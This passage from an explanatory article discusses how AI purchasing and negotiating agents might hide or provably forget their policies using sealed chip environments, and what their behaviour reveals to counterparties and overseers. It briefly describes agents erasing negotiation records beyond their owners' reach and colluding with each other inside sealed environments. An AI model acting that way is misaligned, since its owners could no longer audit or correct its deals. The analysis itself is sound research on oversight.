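
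A program might be able to prove this, even though a person can't. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a chip that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to look into or alter. It can also produce cryptographic evidence, called remote attestation, of exactly which code it is running. Schlegel and Sun cite tests in which this protection slowed language models on Nvidia chips by no more than 7%.

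The same method could let a counterparty check a hidden policy. Suppose a supplier wants to know whether a purchasing agent secretly favours one of the supplier's rivals. Both sides agree on a program that reads the policy inside the sealed environment, reports only whether it favours a rival, and erases everything else. The supplier gets its answer without learning the agent's spending limit.

Schlegel and Sun assume that players can see when another player chooses to forget. This matters because forgetting in secret wouldn't give the others a reason to act differently.

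Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the checking program. They also have to trust that nobody kept a copy outside the sealed environment, and that the one-word answer doesn't carry hidden information. Researchers have extracted secrets from such chips by measuring how long operations take or observing which parts of memory a program uses. Careful design can block some of these attacks, but a company with very valuable secrets may not want to rely on it.

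Forgetting can also conflict with oversight. If two agents negotiate in a sealed environment and then erase the conversation, their owners can't investigate a bad deal afterwards. The environment could keep an encrypted record that only an auditor can open, but then everyone has to trust the auditor again. Sealed environments could also make collusion easier, because they let agents inspect each other completely, and Duclaux and colleagues found full cooperation at every caution level when transparency was complete.

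### What behaviour gives away

The main objection to all these methods is that an agent reveals its policy whenever it acts. Schlegel and Sun give the example of a customer who visits a shop on two days and wants one item each day. The most the customer would pay is the same on both days and is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100.

If the shop remembers the first day, it charges $30 and then raises the price to $60 for a customer who bought. A customer who would pay $50 refuses on the first day to avoid looking keen, and buys for $30 on the second. The shop earns an average of $45 per customer over the two days. If it can prove that it forgets its customers, it charges $50 each day and its average rises to $50, but customers' average gain falls from $32.50 to $25.

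In this example, the customer's limit stays secret for one purchase. Observers can also infer more complicated policies. In *RevengeBench*, language models reconstructed much of hidden programs' behavior by watching them play.

The objection is strongest for rules that an agent applies every day. Hiding these rules delays counterparties only briefly and makes the agent harder for outsiders to check. The objection is weaker for limits that change from deal to deal. A supplier who works out that an agent would have paid $500 last month may learn little about this month's limit if the owner sets a new one for each purchase.

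Overseers also see more than any one counterparty. If an agent makes 10,000 purchases a year from 500 suppliers, each supplier sees 20 of them on average and the owner sees them all. Suppliers could pool what they know, but the owner can also see the agent's instructions and the offers it considered.

Even 10,000 ordinary purchases may show nothing about what the agent would do in a situation that has never come up, such as a supplier offering it a secret payment. A supplier can profit from knowing only the agent's everyday habits, but the owner also needs to know how it would act in rare cases, and has to find out through realistic tests or by examining the agent itself.
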